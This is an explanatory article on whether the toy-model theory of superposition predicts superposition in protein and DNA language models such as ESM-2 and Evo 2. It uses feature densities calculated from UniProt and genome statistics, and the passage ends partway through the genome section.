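# Does the toy-model theory of superposition predict superposition in protein and DNA sequence data?

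## Superposition, and what protein and DNA models learn from

Superposition is a way for a neural network to store more properties of its input than one of its layers has dimensions. A layer holds a list of numbers, its activations, whose length is the layer's width, *m*. If every property took up one number, a layer of width 1,280 could store 1,280 properties. Superposition lets the layer store more by using directions that partly overlap, and later layers can still recover each property with a small error. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained very small networks on artificial data and found superposition when the stored properties were rare, not too unequal in importance and not strongly correlated. Biologists now train far larger networks on protein and genome sequences. Whether the toy-model theory predicts superposition in these networks depends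 on how rare, how unequal in importance and how correlated the properties of those sequences are.

### Features as directions

A property of the input that a model may represent, such as "this residue binds zinc", is a feature. Elhage and colleagues treat the activations of a layer as a sum. Each feature *i* has a direction *w*ᵢ in the layer, and a feature active at strength *f*ᵢ adds *f*ᵢ*w*ᵢ to the total:

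*h* = *f*₁*w*₁ + *f*₂*w*₂ + … + *f*_d *w*_d

A feature may be a complicated function of the input; only the step from features to activations is linear. The next layer can read a feature back by projecting *h* onto that feature's direction. If all the directions have length one and are at right angles to each other, the projection equals *f*ᵢ exactly. But a space of *m* dimensions can contain at most *m* directions that are all at right angles to each other.

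A layer can represent more features if their directions are allowed to overlap a little. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through an example with three features in a plane, their directions 120° apart. If one feature is active at strength 1, projecting onto its own direction gives 1, and projecting onto each of the other two gives −½. A ReLU, a common operation that replaces negative numbers with zero, removes the two false readings, so recovery is exact. If two features are active at strength 1, each reads as ½ instead of 1. If all three are equally active, their directions cancel and the layer holds zero, which cannot be distinguished from the state in which nothing is active. Interference is the contribution of other active features to one feature's readout. In this example, it causes errors only when more than one feature is active.

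A wide layer has room for many more nearly perpendicular directions than a plane does. Elhage and colleagues point out that, for any fixed tolerance, the number of such directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Two random directions in a space of width 1,280 typically overlap by about 1/√1,280, or 0.03. If twenty other features are active at full strength along random directions, they produce a combined error of roughly √(20/1,280), or 0.13, which a threshold can mostly remove from a signal of size 1. With 320 active features, the error is about 0.5, and the readout is of little use. The number of features active at once therefore limits superposition more than the number stored.

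Shi and colleagues set two requirements for superposition. The feature directions must overlap, and a single decoder (any procedure that reads feature values from activations) must recover each feature to a stated accuracy. The second requirement is needed because a layer with overlapping directions can jumble its features beyond recovery. Packing is the number of features that meet both requirements divided by the layer's width. Perpendicular directions cannot give a packing above 1. Packing also depends on the decoder, because a nonlinear decoder can recover features that no linear decoder can recover accurately.

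Interpretability researchers came to superposition while trying to explain why many neurons, the single coordinates of a layer, are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated features. Superposition would explain this, because a layer with more features than neurons cannot have one neuron for each feature. But neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition, if the features lie along perpendicular directions that don't line up with the neurons. Suppose that a layer with two neurons stores "this residue is in a helix" on the first and "this residue is at the protein's surface" on the second. If both directions are rotated by 45°, each neuron responds to both features. The layer still holds only two features in two dimensions, the directions are still perpendicular, and rotating them back restores the original code.

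Such a rotation could occur in the models at issue here. Elhage and colleagues distinguish layers in which an operation such as a ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which encourages features to line up with neurons, from layers in which nothing favors the neurons' axes over other directions. Their examples of the second kind include the vectors that a transformer, the most common architecture for language models, passes from one layer to the next. Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, studied such vectors in a protein model, found that few single neurons matched a known biological property, and took this as a sign of superposition. A rotation alone could produce the same result, so evidence for superposition has to come from finding more recoverable features than the layer has dimensions.

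### Protein and DNA sequences

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and biologists call each link in the chain a residue. There are 20 standard amino acids, each represented by a letter. For example, hen egg-white lysozyme, an enzyme that cuts the cell walls of bacteria, has 129 residues, and its sequence begins KVFGRCELAAAM. The code that Meta released with its protein models includes this sequence as a sample input.

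Eight of the 129 residues are cysteines (letter C), at positions 6, 30, 64, 76, 80, 94, 115 and 127. In the folded protein they form four chemical bridges, called disulfide bonds: 6 with 127, 30 with 115, 64 with 80, and 76 with 94. Positions 6 and 127 are near opposite ends of the sequence but touch in the folded protein. A pair of residues that are close together in the fold is called a contact. Two other residues, a glutamate at position 35 and an aspartate at position 52, carry out most of the cutting reaction.

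Proteins that descend from a common ancestor form a family. The family of hen lysozyme includes the lysozymes of other animals and α-lactalbumin, a milk protein that has kept the fold and the four disulfide bridges but does not cut cell walls. Biologists compare the sequences of related proteins in an alignment, a table with one protein per row and corresponding positions in the same column. In the lysozyme family, the cysteine columns hardly vary, many others vary freely, and some pairs of columns vary together, which is called covariation. A domain is a part of a protein that folds and recurs as a unit. Lysozyme has one domain, according to the family databases, and larger proteins have several. A motif is a short recurring pattern, such as the spacing of the cysteines at positions 76, 80 and 94, which biologists can use to recognise members of the lysozyme family.

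DNA has four letters, the nucleotides A, C, G and T, and a sequence of three specifies one amino acid. The 129 amino acids of lysozyme therefore correspond to 387 nucleotides. In the chicken genome, these are split among four coding pieces, called exons, with non-coding stretches, called introns, between them. Regulatory proteins bind to short motifs around genes, and much of a typical animal genome consists of repeats and other DNA far from any gene.

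For a model that computes one vector per position, the natural unit of input is one position together with its surroundings. Position 6 of lysozyme then has many features at once: it is a cysteine, it has a bridge to another residue, it sits in a helix, and it belongs to a lysozyme. Some features are active at far more positions than others. "This residue takes part in the cutting" is active at two of lysozyme's 129 positions, while "this protein is a lysozyme" is active at all of them and at almost no position of any other protein.

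### The training of ESM-2 and Evo 2

A protein language model is a network that learns to predict hidden or next letters of protein sequences, and a DNA language model does the same for DNA. Neither needs labels from biologists. According to *‘Bingo’*, which uses Meta's ESM-2 family of protein models to predict essential genes, ESM-2's training hides 15% of the positions in each sequence. The model assigns a probability to every amino acid at each hidden position, and the loss is the sum of −log *p*(*x*ᵢ | visible letters) over those positions, where *x*ᵢ is the true letter. If training hides the cysteine at position 127 of lysozyme, its partner at position 6 is probably still visible, and the model can use it to predict the hidden letter.

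In *Evolutionary-scale prediction of atomic level protein structure with a language model*, Lin, Akin and colleagues (2022) expected that a model could not do this well without learning something about the structures that give rise to the patterns, and they built versions from 8 million to 15 billion parameters to test this. *Endowing protein language models with structural knowledge* reports that training draws evenly from about 43 million clusters of similar sequences, rather than from the raw databases, so the model sees roughly 65 million distinct sequences. Having thousands of near-copies in the databases therefore adds little to a protein's weight in training.

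Evo 2, a DNA model from the Arc Institute, learns to predict the next letter from the letters before it. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues (2025), in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, made each nucleotide one token, the unit of sequence that a model reads. The largest version trained on 9.3 trillion tokens from bacteria, archaea, eukaryotes (animals, plants, fungi and their relatives) and the viruses that infect bacteria. Training began with windows of 1,024 letters and then 8,192, mostly from in and around genes, and ended with windows of up to a million. Because the model predicts each letter only from earlier ones, the letters for position 6 on the coding strand of the lysozyme gene can help it predict those for position 127, but not the other way round.

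Superposition is a claim about the number of features relative to a model's width, so the widths of the models matter throughout. Simon and Zou give the width of the smallest ESM-2 model, NVIDIA's *ESM-2* documentation lists the widths of two larger ones, and Brixi and colleagues give the widths of the Evo 2 models.

| Model | Parameters | Layers | Width *m* |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESM-2 | 8 million | 6 | 320 |
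| ESM-2 | 650 million | 33 | 1,280 |
| ESM-2 | 3 billion | 36 | 2,560 |
| Evo 2 | 1.1 billion | 25 | 1,920 |
| Evo 2 | 6.5 billion | 32 | 4,096 |
| Evo 2 | 40.3 billion | 50 | 8,192 |

The theory's conditions also depend on choices about the training data and loss, which can make the statistics a model learns from differ considerably from those in nature. Brixi and colleagues multiplied the loss on repetitive DNA by 0.1. A feature's importance is how much the training loss rises when the model does not represent it, so this weighting made features of repeats less important, however common repeats are in genomes. The team also left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, so features specific to those viruses are nearly absent from the training data.

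### Sparse autoencoders and the missing list of features

To look for features inside a trained model, researchers often use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the first one's activations from a few active units out of a large set. Each unit, or latent, has a direction *d*ᵢ in the layer and a strength *a*ᵢ that depends on the activation vector *x*. The reconstruction is

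*x* ≈ *b* + *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + … + *a*_n *d*_n

where *b* is a constant vector and most of the strengths are zero on any one input. Training rewards a close match and either penalises active latents or caps their number. The formula has the same form as the sum of features above, and the hope is that the latents will settle on the model's own features.

Simon and Zou trained a sparse autoencoder for each layer of the smallest ESM-2, with about 10,000 latents for 320 dimensions. MIT CSAIL's *Researchers glimpse the inner workings of protein language models* describes a similar expansion, from 480 neurons to about 20,000 units, which lets a single unit represent a property that several neurons had shared. For Evo 2, Brixi and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on layer 26 activations from a billion nucleotides, half from eukaryotes and half from bacteria and archaea.

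The experimenter picks the number of latents before training, so ten thousand latents for a layer of width 320 do not show that the layer stores ten thousand features. A sparse autoencoder can also split one feature into several latents. Each latent is therefore a candidate feature that researchers have to check against other evidence.

Elhage and colleagues had no list of true features for any real task, so they made up the features in their toy models. Each feature was zero with a chosen probability and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. They therefore knew every feature's density (the probability that it is active on one input), its importance (its chosen weight in the loss), and its co-activation with other features (the probability that one is active given that another is). They also thought it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". For proteins and genomes,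 researchers can't choose these quantities and have to measure them, which requires a list of features to start from.

No such list of features exists, and what would belong on it is unsettled. Elhage and colleagues considered defining features as properties that people can understand, but objected that a network that predicts protein structure might rely on a chemical pattern nobody has described yet. They preferred to define a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. This definition allows for unknown features but gives no way to list them.

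Biologists' annotations are the usual stand-in for the true features. Swiss-Prot, a database of proteins with expert notes, marks features such as which residues bind a metal, form a disulfide bond or lie in a named domain. Simon and Zou tested their latents against 433 of these labels, which accounted for less than 20% of the latents. The rest might be noise, fragments of features, or biology that Swiss-Prot does not record. Brixi and colleagues found what looks like unrecorded biology in Evo 2. One latent is active on prophages, which are viral DNA lodged in bacterial genomes, and also on some regions that their annotation software had not marked as viral but that contain genes typical of prophages.

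A label can also cover far more positions than a latent does. One of Simon and Zou's latents is active at two conserved positions in the domain of tyrosine recombinases, enzymes that cut and rejoin DNA. It was never active outside that domain in their test set, but the domain is hundreds of residues long, so the latent covered only 1.1% of the positions that carry the label. Simon and Zou handled this by counting a domain as found if the latent was active anywhere in it. The mismatch is a bigger problem for the theory of superposition, because if the latent is a true feature of the model, a density taken from the Swiss-Prot label would be about 90 times too high.

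## When toy models store more features than dimensions

Elhage and colleagues made up the features in their toy model, so they could change how rare or important a feature was and see the effect on the trained network. The conditions for superposition come from these experiments and from later calculations on the same model and closely related ones.

### The model

The input is a list *x* of *n* feature values, each zero with probability *S*, the sparsity, and otherwise spread evenly between 0 and 1. The density is therefore *p* = 1 − *S*. In most of the experiments all features have the same density and are independent of each other. A matrix *W* compresses the *n* values into *m* numbers, and its transpose expands them again:

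*h* = *Wx*

*x′* = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*) = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*Wx* + *b*)

Column *i* of *W* is the direction of feature *i*. The entry of *W*ᵀ*W* in row *i* and column *j* is the overlap between the directions of features *i* and *j*, which is also the false reading on feature *i* when feature *j* is active at strength 1. The bias *b*, a constant for each feature, can set the output for a dropped feature to that feature's average value. A negative bias can also cancel small false readings, although it lowers the true readings a little.

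Training minimises the squared error, with each feature weighted by its importance *I*ᵢ:

*L* = Σₓ Σᵢ *I*ᵢ (*x*ᵢ − *x′*ᵢ)²

The network's only task is to reproduce its input. If *n* is larger than *m*, it must either drop some features or let directions overlap. Two quantities computed from the trained matrix show which it did. The first is the length of column *i*, which is close to 1 if the network stores feature *i* and close to 0 if it does not. The second is the sum of (*Ŵ*ᵢ·*W*ⱼ)² over all other features *j*, where *Ŵ*ᵢ is column *i* rescaled to length 1. This sum is zero if feature *i* has a dimension to itself. If it is 1 or more, some group of other features can activate that direction as strongly as feature *i* itself.

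### Twenty features in five dimensions

In one experiment, Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 20 features and 5 dimensions. Each feature was 0.7 times as important as the one before it, so the first was almost 900 times as important as the last. When all features were active on every input, the network kept the five most important features along perpendicular directions and dropped the other fifteen. When features were active less often, it stored more than five. The less important features overlapped first, and the most important ones overlapped only when features were active even less often. The first overlapping arrangement to appear was the opposite pair, in which two features point in exactly opposite directions. Networks with 80 features and 20 dimensions behaved similarly.

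In a smaller experiment, Elhage and colleagues trained a network to represent five features of varying importance in two dimensions. When the features were dense, the network stored two of them. At a density of 0.2 it stored four, as two opposite pairs, and at 0.1 it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

Density determines how often several features are active together, which is when interference causes most of its error. With 20 independent features at a density of 0.01, about 82% of inputs have no active feature, 17% have exactly one, and fewer than 2% have two or more. At a density of 0.3, more than 99% of inputs have at least two. When features are rare, a network can therefore store many of them in overlapping directions and make serious errors on only a small share of inputs.

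### Why a linear model gains nothing from overlap

Elhage and colleagues also trained a version without the ReLU. It stored the *m* most important features and dropped the rest, whatever the density. Principal component analysis, a standard method that keeps the directions along which the data vary most, would do the same.

The earlier example of three directions at 120° shows why. With one feature active at strength 1, the linear readings of 1, −½ and −½ have squared errors that add up to ½. A network that keeps two perpendicular features and drops the third has a squared error of 1 on a third of such inputs, or ⅓ on average. Shortening the three directions so that the readings become ⅔, −⅓ and −⅓ reduces the overlapping network's error to ⅓ as well, so overlap at best ties with dropping a feature. Shi and colleagues give the general limit. For *n* uncorrelated features of equal variance,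 any linear readout from *m* dimensions leaves an error of at least *n* − *m* times that variance. Dropping *n* − *m* features and predicting their averages leaves exactly this minimum error.

Making features rarer does not help a linear model store more features than it has dimensions. A false reading occurs whenever the interfering feature is active, and dropping a feature causes an error whenever that feature is active, so both expected errors are proportional to *p*. With a ReLU, two features stored in opposite directions cause error only when both are active, which happens with probability *p*² if the features are independent.

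Even the small overlaps possible in a wide layer, about 0.03 at a width of 1,280, can add up to a large error. If such a layer stores 10,000 features and one of them is active, the other 9,999 each give a false reading of about that size, and the squares of these readings sum to roughly 7.8. Leaving out the active feature would give a squared error of 1. A threshold that sets small readings to zero removes nearly all of the 7.8, and storing so many features is worthwhile only with such a threshold.

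A nonlinear readout does little for reconstruction if the feature directions stay perpendicular. *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (2026) analyses a related model with no bias and an odd power, such as a cube, in place of the ReLU. Without superposition, the nonlinear network's lowest loss is of the same order as a linear network's, so the large gain requires both nonlinearity and overlapping directions.

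### Dropped, shared or dedicated

In the toy model a feature can be dropped, share dimensions with other features, or have a dimension to itself. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with two features and a single dimension. They varied the second feature's importance from a tenth to ten times that of the first, and varied the density of both from 1 to 0.01. At each setting they trained ten networks, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the rest. The result is a phase diagram, a map of which outcome occurs under which conditions, with sharp boundaries between the outcomes. When the features were dense, the second feature went directly from being dropped to having the dimension to itself as its importance rose. When they were sparse, there was a region between these outcomes in which the features shared the dimension by pointing in opposite directions.

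This case can be calculated by hand. Suppose both features have importance 1 and the model has no bias. Each feature is active with probability *p*, and both are active together with probability *q*. The losses of three candidate arrangements are as follows (own calculation).

| Arrangement | *W* | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Keep one feature and drop the other | [1, 0] | *p*/3 |
| Opposite directions | [1, −1] | *q*/3 |
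| Same direction (merged) | [1/√2, 1/√2] | *p*/3 − *q*/4 |

Dropping a feature adds a loss equal to its average squared value, which is ⅓ when the feature is active. With opposite directions, *h* = *x*₁ − *x*₂, and errors occur only when both features are active. The readout then gives the difference for the larger value and zero for the smaller, so both readings are wrong by the smaller value. The square of the smaller of two random values between 0 and 1 averages 1/6, so the two errors together add an average loss of *q*/3. In the merged arrangement, the readout gives (*x*₁ + *x*₂)/2 for both features. The squared errors sum to (*x*₁ − *x*₂)²/2, which averages *p*/3 − *q*/4.

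Opposite directions have a lower loss than merging when *q*/3 < *p*/3 − *q*/4, which means that the co-activation, *q*/*p*, is below 4/7, or about 0.57. They also have a lower loss than dropping a feature whenever *q* < *p*. For independent features, *q* = *p*², so the co-activation equals the density *p*, and opposite directions have the lowest loss of the three at any density below 0.57. If the two directions can also change their length together, the limit rises to 0.58.

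By the same calculation, the less important the second feature is, the sparser the features must be for an opposite pair to be better than dropping it. Suppose the second feature has importance *I*, less than 1. Dropping it gives an expected loss of *Ip*/3, while storing both features as an opposite pair gives (1 + *I*)*q*/6. For independent features, the pair is better when *p* is below 2*I*/(1 + *I*). This threshold is about 0.18 if the second feature is a tenth as important as the first, and about 0.02 if it is a hundredth as important.

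Elhage and colleagues compared their trained networks with a theoretical phase diagram for this case, which covered keeping either feature or giving the two opposite directions, but not merging them. In a comment published with their paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the two-feature case without bias exactly. He found an additional regime, when density is high and both features are important, in which both weights are close to 1/√2. He called the features in this regime "confused" and noted that it occurs even when they are independent. This is the merged arrangement in the calculation above, which has the lowest loss when the density of two independent features exceeds 4/7. Both features then affect the layer, but it doesn't preserve their separate values, so they overlap without being in superposition.

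The confused regime depends partly on the network having no bias. With a bias, the network can output the average value *p*/2 for a dropped feature, which lowers the loss from dropping it to *p*/3 − *p*²/4. Merging independent features gives the same loss. Merging is then better than dropping only if the features are positively correlated.

The limit of 4/7 also depends on features taking values between 0 and 1. Many biological features are either present or absent, such as "this residue is a cysteine". If both features have value 1 whenever they are active, dropping one gives a loss of *p*, storing them in opposite directions gives 2*q*, and merging them gives *p* − *q*, so opposite directions are best only when co-activation is below ⅓. Shi and colleagues study the same on/off case for independent features and get a limit of ½, because they compare opposite directions only with dropping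 one feature and predicting zero for it. They also note that predicting the average would be better than predicting zero. When that prediction is allowed, the limit for independent features is again ⅓.

### Dimensions per feature

For larger networks, Elhage and colleagues measured how many dimensions each stored feature takes up on average:

*D*\* = *m* / ‖*W*‖²

Here ‖*W*‖² is the sum of the squared lengths of the columns. Stored features have columns of length about 1 and dropped features have columns of length about 0, so the sum is roughly the number of stored features. If the network can read them all back accurately, *D*\* is roughly the inverse of the packing. The team trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions at many densities. As the density fell, *D*\* first stayed near 1, where each stored feature takes up a whole dimension. It then stayed near ½ over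 a wide range of densities, where the features had formed opposite pairs, two to a dimension. As long as there were many more features than dimensions, the exact number of features made little difference, and doubling the number of dimensions doubled the number of features stored.

An individual feature's share of the dimensions is

*D*ᵢ = ‖*W*ᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (*Ŵ*ᵢ·*W*ⱼ)²

where the sum now includes the feature itself. A feature with a dedicated dimension has a share of 1, and a feature in an opposite pair has 1/(1 + 1) = ½. The shares clustered at these and a few other fractions, including ⅔ for triangles, ¾ for tetrahedra and ⅖ for pentagons. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, call the same quantity capacity and prove that the shares cannot add up to more than *m*. This limits how the dimensions can be divided, though not how many features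 can have some share of them.

Later mathematical work explains part of this geometry. In *Spectral Superposition*, Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) prove that when the shares use up the whole width, the features fall into groups that occupy perpendicular parts of the space, so each feature interferes only with others in its group. According to *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026), equal activation probabilities sometimes lead to something close to an equiangular tight frame, in which the directions are evenly spread and every pair overlaps equally.

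Much of this may not carry over to large models. Elhage and colleagues thought the shapes might be partly a quirk of their toy model. The shapes are clearest in networks with few dimensions and few features active at once, whereas a protein model has hundreds or thousands of dimensions. In *Emergent phases of superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) scaled the same model up to 10,000 features, about 50 of them active on an average input. In narrow networks, the features split into two groups, one with columns of similar length and the other with columns close to zero, although all the features had the same density and importance. The narrow networks still stored more features than they had dimensions. As the width increased, the stored group grew until it included all 10,000.

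The width at which every feature gets a direction follows from comparing two costs. Dropping a feature costs an amount proportional to *p*, whatever the width. In a network that stores everything, the interference cost per feature is proportional to *np*² log(1/*p*)/*m*, which falls as the network gets wider. The costs are comparable when

*m* ≈ *np* log(1/*p*)

up to a constant factor that depends on how much the feature values vary. In the experiment by Guo and colleagues the expression is about 265, so a few hundred dimensions should be enough for 10,000 features. Dividing *n* by this width gives a rough packing of 1/(*p* log(1/*p*)), which is about 4 at a density of 0.1, about 22 at 0.01 and about 145 at 0.001, again up to the constant. Unequal frequencies push the transition to larger widths.

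Elhage and colleagues had derived an expression of the same form by a different method, treating the toy model as compressed sensing, the mathematical study of how to recover a list that is mostly zeros from a small number of measurements. A known lower bound on the number of measurements then becomes an upper limit on superposition. Because the two results agree, the dependence on density is more credible than the particular polygons, although both results assume that features are either independent or constrained only by sparsity.

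### The kurtosis threshold

Scherlis and colleagues studied a different toy model, in which the network has to calculate something from its features instead of copying them. The inputs are independent features *x*ᵢ, each rescaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The correct answer is a weighted sum of their squares:

*y* = Σᵢ *v*ᵢ*x*ᵢ²

The network has fewer neurons than there are features. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the inputs and squares it, and the output is the total plus a constant. Squaring a sum of two features produces their product as well as their squares, and the products do not belong in the answer. The expected squared error is

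*E*[*L*] = (*k* − 1) Σᵢ (‖*W*ᵢ‖² − *v*ᵢ)² + 2 Σ (*W*ᵢ·*W*ⱼ)²

where the second sum runs over pairs of different features. The first term is the error in the weights the network gives to the squares, and the second is the error from unwanted products, which appear when feature directions overlap.

The number *k* is the kurtosis of the features, the average fourth power of a feature's distance from its mean, divided by its squared variance. It is 3 for a normal distribution and much higher for a feature that is close to its mean on most inputs but occasionally far from it. If *k* is large, errors in the squares add far more to the loss than a few unwanted products do, so overlap is worthwhile.

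The threshold comes from how much each extra fraction of a dimension lowers the loss. Scherlis and colleagues show that when *k* is above 3, each further fraction given to the same feature lowers the loss less than the one before, so the best solution can divide a dimension among several features. When *k* is below 3, each further fraction lowers the loss more than the last, and the best solution gives every feature either a whole dimension or nothing. At exactly 3, every fraction lowers the loss equally, so sharing has no advantage.

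For a feature that is either on or off, the kurtosis is

*k* = 1/(*p*(1 − *p*)) − 3

This kurtosis is above 3 when *p*(1 − *p*) is below 1/6, which means a density below about 0.21 or above about 0.79 (own calculation). The upper range is included because a feature that is almost always on is rarely absent. The threshold also depends on the values a feature takes when it is active. For features that are zero when inactive and uniformly distributed around zero when active, Scherlis and colleagues calculate a kurtosis of 9/(5*p*), which exceeds 3 at any density below 0.6.

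A kurtosis above 3 makes sharing possible, but only features of intermediate importance share. In this model, a feature shares dimensions if its weight *v*ᵢ lies between 2*λ*/(*k* − 1) and *λ*, where the available width determines *λ*. Features with larger weights get a dimension each, and the network drops those with smaller weights. The largest weight in the sharing range is therefore (*k* − 1)/2 times the smallest. For on/off features, that ratio is about 3.6 at a density of 0.1, about 49 at 0.01 and about 500 at 0.001, so rarer features can differ more in importance and still share. The range is even wider if importance is measured by the loss from dropping a feature, since that loss grows with the square of *v*ᵢ.

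Shi and colleagues caution against using the threshold as a general test for superposition, since it holds for a quadratic loss and independent, centered features. Centering matters especially for on/off features, because it gives inactive ones a small negative value instead of zero. Other models have boundaries in different places. Scherlis and colleagues trained their own toy model and the copying model of Elhage and colleagues with several activation functions, and found that features shared dimensions over a narrower range of conditions in their own model. With six features in three dimensions, the copying model sometimes kept a feature in superposition even when it was orders of magnitude more important than the others. Their own model showed the same general pattern with each activation function they tried. Dense features switched suddenly between being dropped and having a dedicated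 dimension, while sparse features shared dimensions under some conditions.

### Conditions to test on protein and DNA sequences

The most basic condition for superposition is having more useful features than dimensions. A feature is useful if representing it lowers the training loss. With 20 equally important features and 20 dimensions, no feature needs to share a dimension. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes a run of this kind in which about 82% of features still seemed to be in superposition at a density of 0.01, because the model had trained for only 1,500 steps. After 8,000 steps, every feature had its own dimension. In the same experiments, which used up to eight times as many features as dimensions, superposition took over at higher densities when there were more features per dimension.

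The other conditions concern the statistics of the features and the way later layers read them:

- Density should be low. For on/off features the small models put the limit between about 0.2 and 0.33, but a packing far above 1 requires densities of around 0.01 or less.
- Importance should be comparable. The spread to allow depends on density, so a measurement of importance is hard to interpret without one of density.
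- Correlation should be weak. For independent features co-activation equals density, so any excess of co-activation over density measures how far a pair departs from the experiments described here. Opposite directions lose their advantage for an on/off pair once co-activation reaches about ⅓.
- The readout should be nonlinear. Elhage and colleagues included the ReLU because a real network that computes with its features passes them through an activation function. Protein and DNA language models do this too, so of all the conditions this one depends least on the sequences.

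## How rare features are in protein and DNA sequences

The density of a feature depends on what counts as one input, which for a protein could be a single residue or the whole sequence. Release 2026_04 of Swiss-Prot, a database maintained by the UniProt consortium, lists 181,831 active-site residues, which take part directly in the reaction that an enzyme speeds up (UniProt, 2026). They make up only 0.09% of the 209 million residues, but 19% of the 576,073 proteins have at least one. For binding sites, the density is about 0.006 per residue and 0.39 per protein. By the kurtosis threshold of Scherlis and colleagues, on/off features can share dimensions at densities below about 0.21. Binding sites would therefore meet the threshold if each input is a residue, but not if it is a whole protein.

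The density in the theory is per token (per residue for ESM-2 and per nucleotide for Evo 2), because superposition concerns how many features a single vector holds. Biologists often average the vectors of all residues to classify a whole protein, but the average mixes features from hundreds of positions, so far more features are active in it than in any one residue's vector.

The unit makes little difference for features that hold throughout a protein. About 59% of the proteins in Swiss-Prot come from bacteria, and "this protein is bacterial" is active at every residue of those proteins, so its density is near 0.6 by either count. For DNA, the two counts can differ greatly. A million letters of the human genome contain six or seven protein-coding genes on average, so almost any window of that length includes some coding sequence, although only about 1% of the letters are coding.

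### Densities of protein features

The densities in the table below are our own calculations from UniProt's counts. UniProt counts some features as segments, so we used typical lengths: 10 residues for a helix, 5.5 for a strand, 21 for a transmembrane segment and 25 for a zinc finger. Helices and strands are the two regular shapes that protein chains fold into, a transmembrane segment crosses a cell membrane, and a zinc finger is a small domain that a zinc ion holds together. Each disulfide bond counts as two residues and each binding site as one. The last column gives the kurtosis of an on/off feature with that density. The kurtosis must exceed 3 for sharing.

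| Feature of a residue | Density per residue | Share of proteins | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is leucine, the most common letter | 0.096 | nearly all | 8.5 |
| Is tryptophan, the rarest letter | 0.011 | most | 89 |
| Lies in a helix | 0.34 | 0.90 (known structures) | 1.5 |
| Lies in a strand | 0.19 | 0.84 (known structures) | 3.5 |
| Lies in a transmembrane segment | 0.039 | 0.14 | 24 |
| Belongs to a binding site | 0.0064 | 0.39 | 150 |
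| Lies in a zinc finger | 0.0037 | 0.023 | 270 |
| Forms a disulfide bond | 0.0014 | 0.066 | 700 |
| Belongs to an active site | 0.00087 | 0.19 | 1,100 |

All twenty amino acids pass the threshold, and an amino acid with the average density of 0.05 has a kurtosis of 18. Helix clearly fails. Strand is borderline, since an average length of 6 residues instead of 5.5 would raise its density to 0.21. The remaining features pass easily.

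Broad categories tend not to be sparse, even when their members are. Release 29.0 of Pfam (December 2015), a database of protein families and domains, matched 76% of the sequences in UniProt's full collection and 55% of their residues. The feature "this residue lies in some known domain" therefore has a density of about 0.55 and a kurtosis of 1.0, whereas a feature for zinc fingers, one type of domain, has a kurtosis in the hundreds.

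### Missing annotation

Swiss-Prot marks helices only where someone has determined the structure by experiment, so their density should be calculated from the proteins with marked helices, not the whole database. Swiss-Prot lists 446,548 helices in 35,888 proteins, an average of 12.4 per protein. If each helix has 10 residues and these proteins have the database's average length of 363 residues, about 34% of their residues lie in a helix. Their average length would have to exceed about 590 residues for the density to fall below 0.21. Dividing the same 4.5 million or so helix residues by all the residues in Swiss-Prot would give a density of only 0.02, well below the 0.21 threshold.

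The bias is smaller for enzymes. UniProt describes a catalysed reaction for 260,819 proteins but marks active-site residues in only 108,030. If every protein with a described reaction had as many active-site residues as the annotated ones, the density would rise from 0.0009 to about 0.002. That estimate is probably too high, since some enzymes work only by holding their targets in place. Both densities are at most about a hundredth of the threshold, so the missing labels don't affect the prediction for active sites.

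Most known proteins have no expert annotation. In January, UniProt (2026) counted 203 million proteins in its full collection, of which only 574,627, or about one in 350, were in Swiss-Prot, the expert-annotated section. Automatic methods cover more. The InterPro database, which combines Pfam with similar resources, covers 81.7% of a 2023 release of the full collection (EMBL-EBI, *InterPro 96.0 released*), leaving nearly a fifth without a match to any known family or domain. When a feature is present but unlabelled, its measured density is too low.

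Other errors make the density estimates too high. Twenty species supply 21% of Swiss-Prot's entries, with humans and mice at the top, whereas ESM-2's training draws evenly from clusters of similar sequences. Disulfide bonds are common in proteins that animal cells secrete, so they may be more frequent in Swiss-Prot than in the training data. The estimate is also too high when a label is broader than the model's feature, as with the tyrosine recombinase domain.

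### Densities in genomes

Commonly quoted sizes give rough feature densities for genomes (own calculation). The human genome has about 3.1 billion letters and 20,000 protein-coding genes, close to the 20,429 human proteins in Swiss-Prot. An average gene encodes about 560 amino acids and has nine introns, and its exons add up to 3,400 letters. Each intron has two splice sites, which are its boundaries with the neighboring exons. A promoter is the region where a cell starts to copy a gene, and the table counts only its central 100 letters. Transposable elements are sequences that can copy or move themselves within a genome, and their remains make up nearly half of the human genome.

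| Feature of a letter in the human genome | Density per letter | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|
| Is a given nucleotide, if all four are equally common | 0.25 | 2.3 |
| Lies in a transposable element | 0.45 | 1.0 |
| Lies in an exon | 0.022 | 43 |
| Lies in coding sequence | 0.011 | 89 |
| Lies in a central promoter | 0.00065 | 1,500 |
| Marks a splice site | 0.00012 | 8,300 |

The density of promoters depends on where one draws their borders. At 1,000 letters per promoter, it is ten times higher, but still far below the threshold.

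Densities also differ greatly between organisms. In the bacterium *Escherichia coli*, about 87% of the genome codes for proteins. An on/off feature this common has a kurtosis of 5.8, which passes the threshold, because it is rarely absent. But genes can lie on either strand of the DNA, and Evo 2 reads one strand at a time. If genes divide evenly between the strands, the feature "this letter is coding on the strand that the model reads" has a density of about 0.44 and fails the threshold. Coding sequence is much more common in Evo 2's training data than in the human genome, because the model trained on many bacterial genomes, and at first mostly on windows in and around genes.

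### Features that exclude each other

The threshold assumes independent features, but the letters at one position are not independent, because exactly one of them is present. G and C make up about 41% of the human genome, so each has a density of about 0.205 and a kurtosis of 3.1, which passes the threshold. A and T each have a density of about 0.295 and a kurtosis of 1.8, which fails. A network has no obvious reason to treat the two pairs differently, so the threshold means little here.

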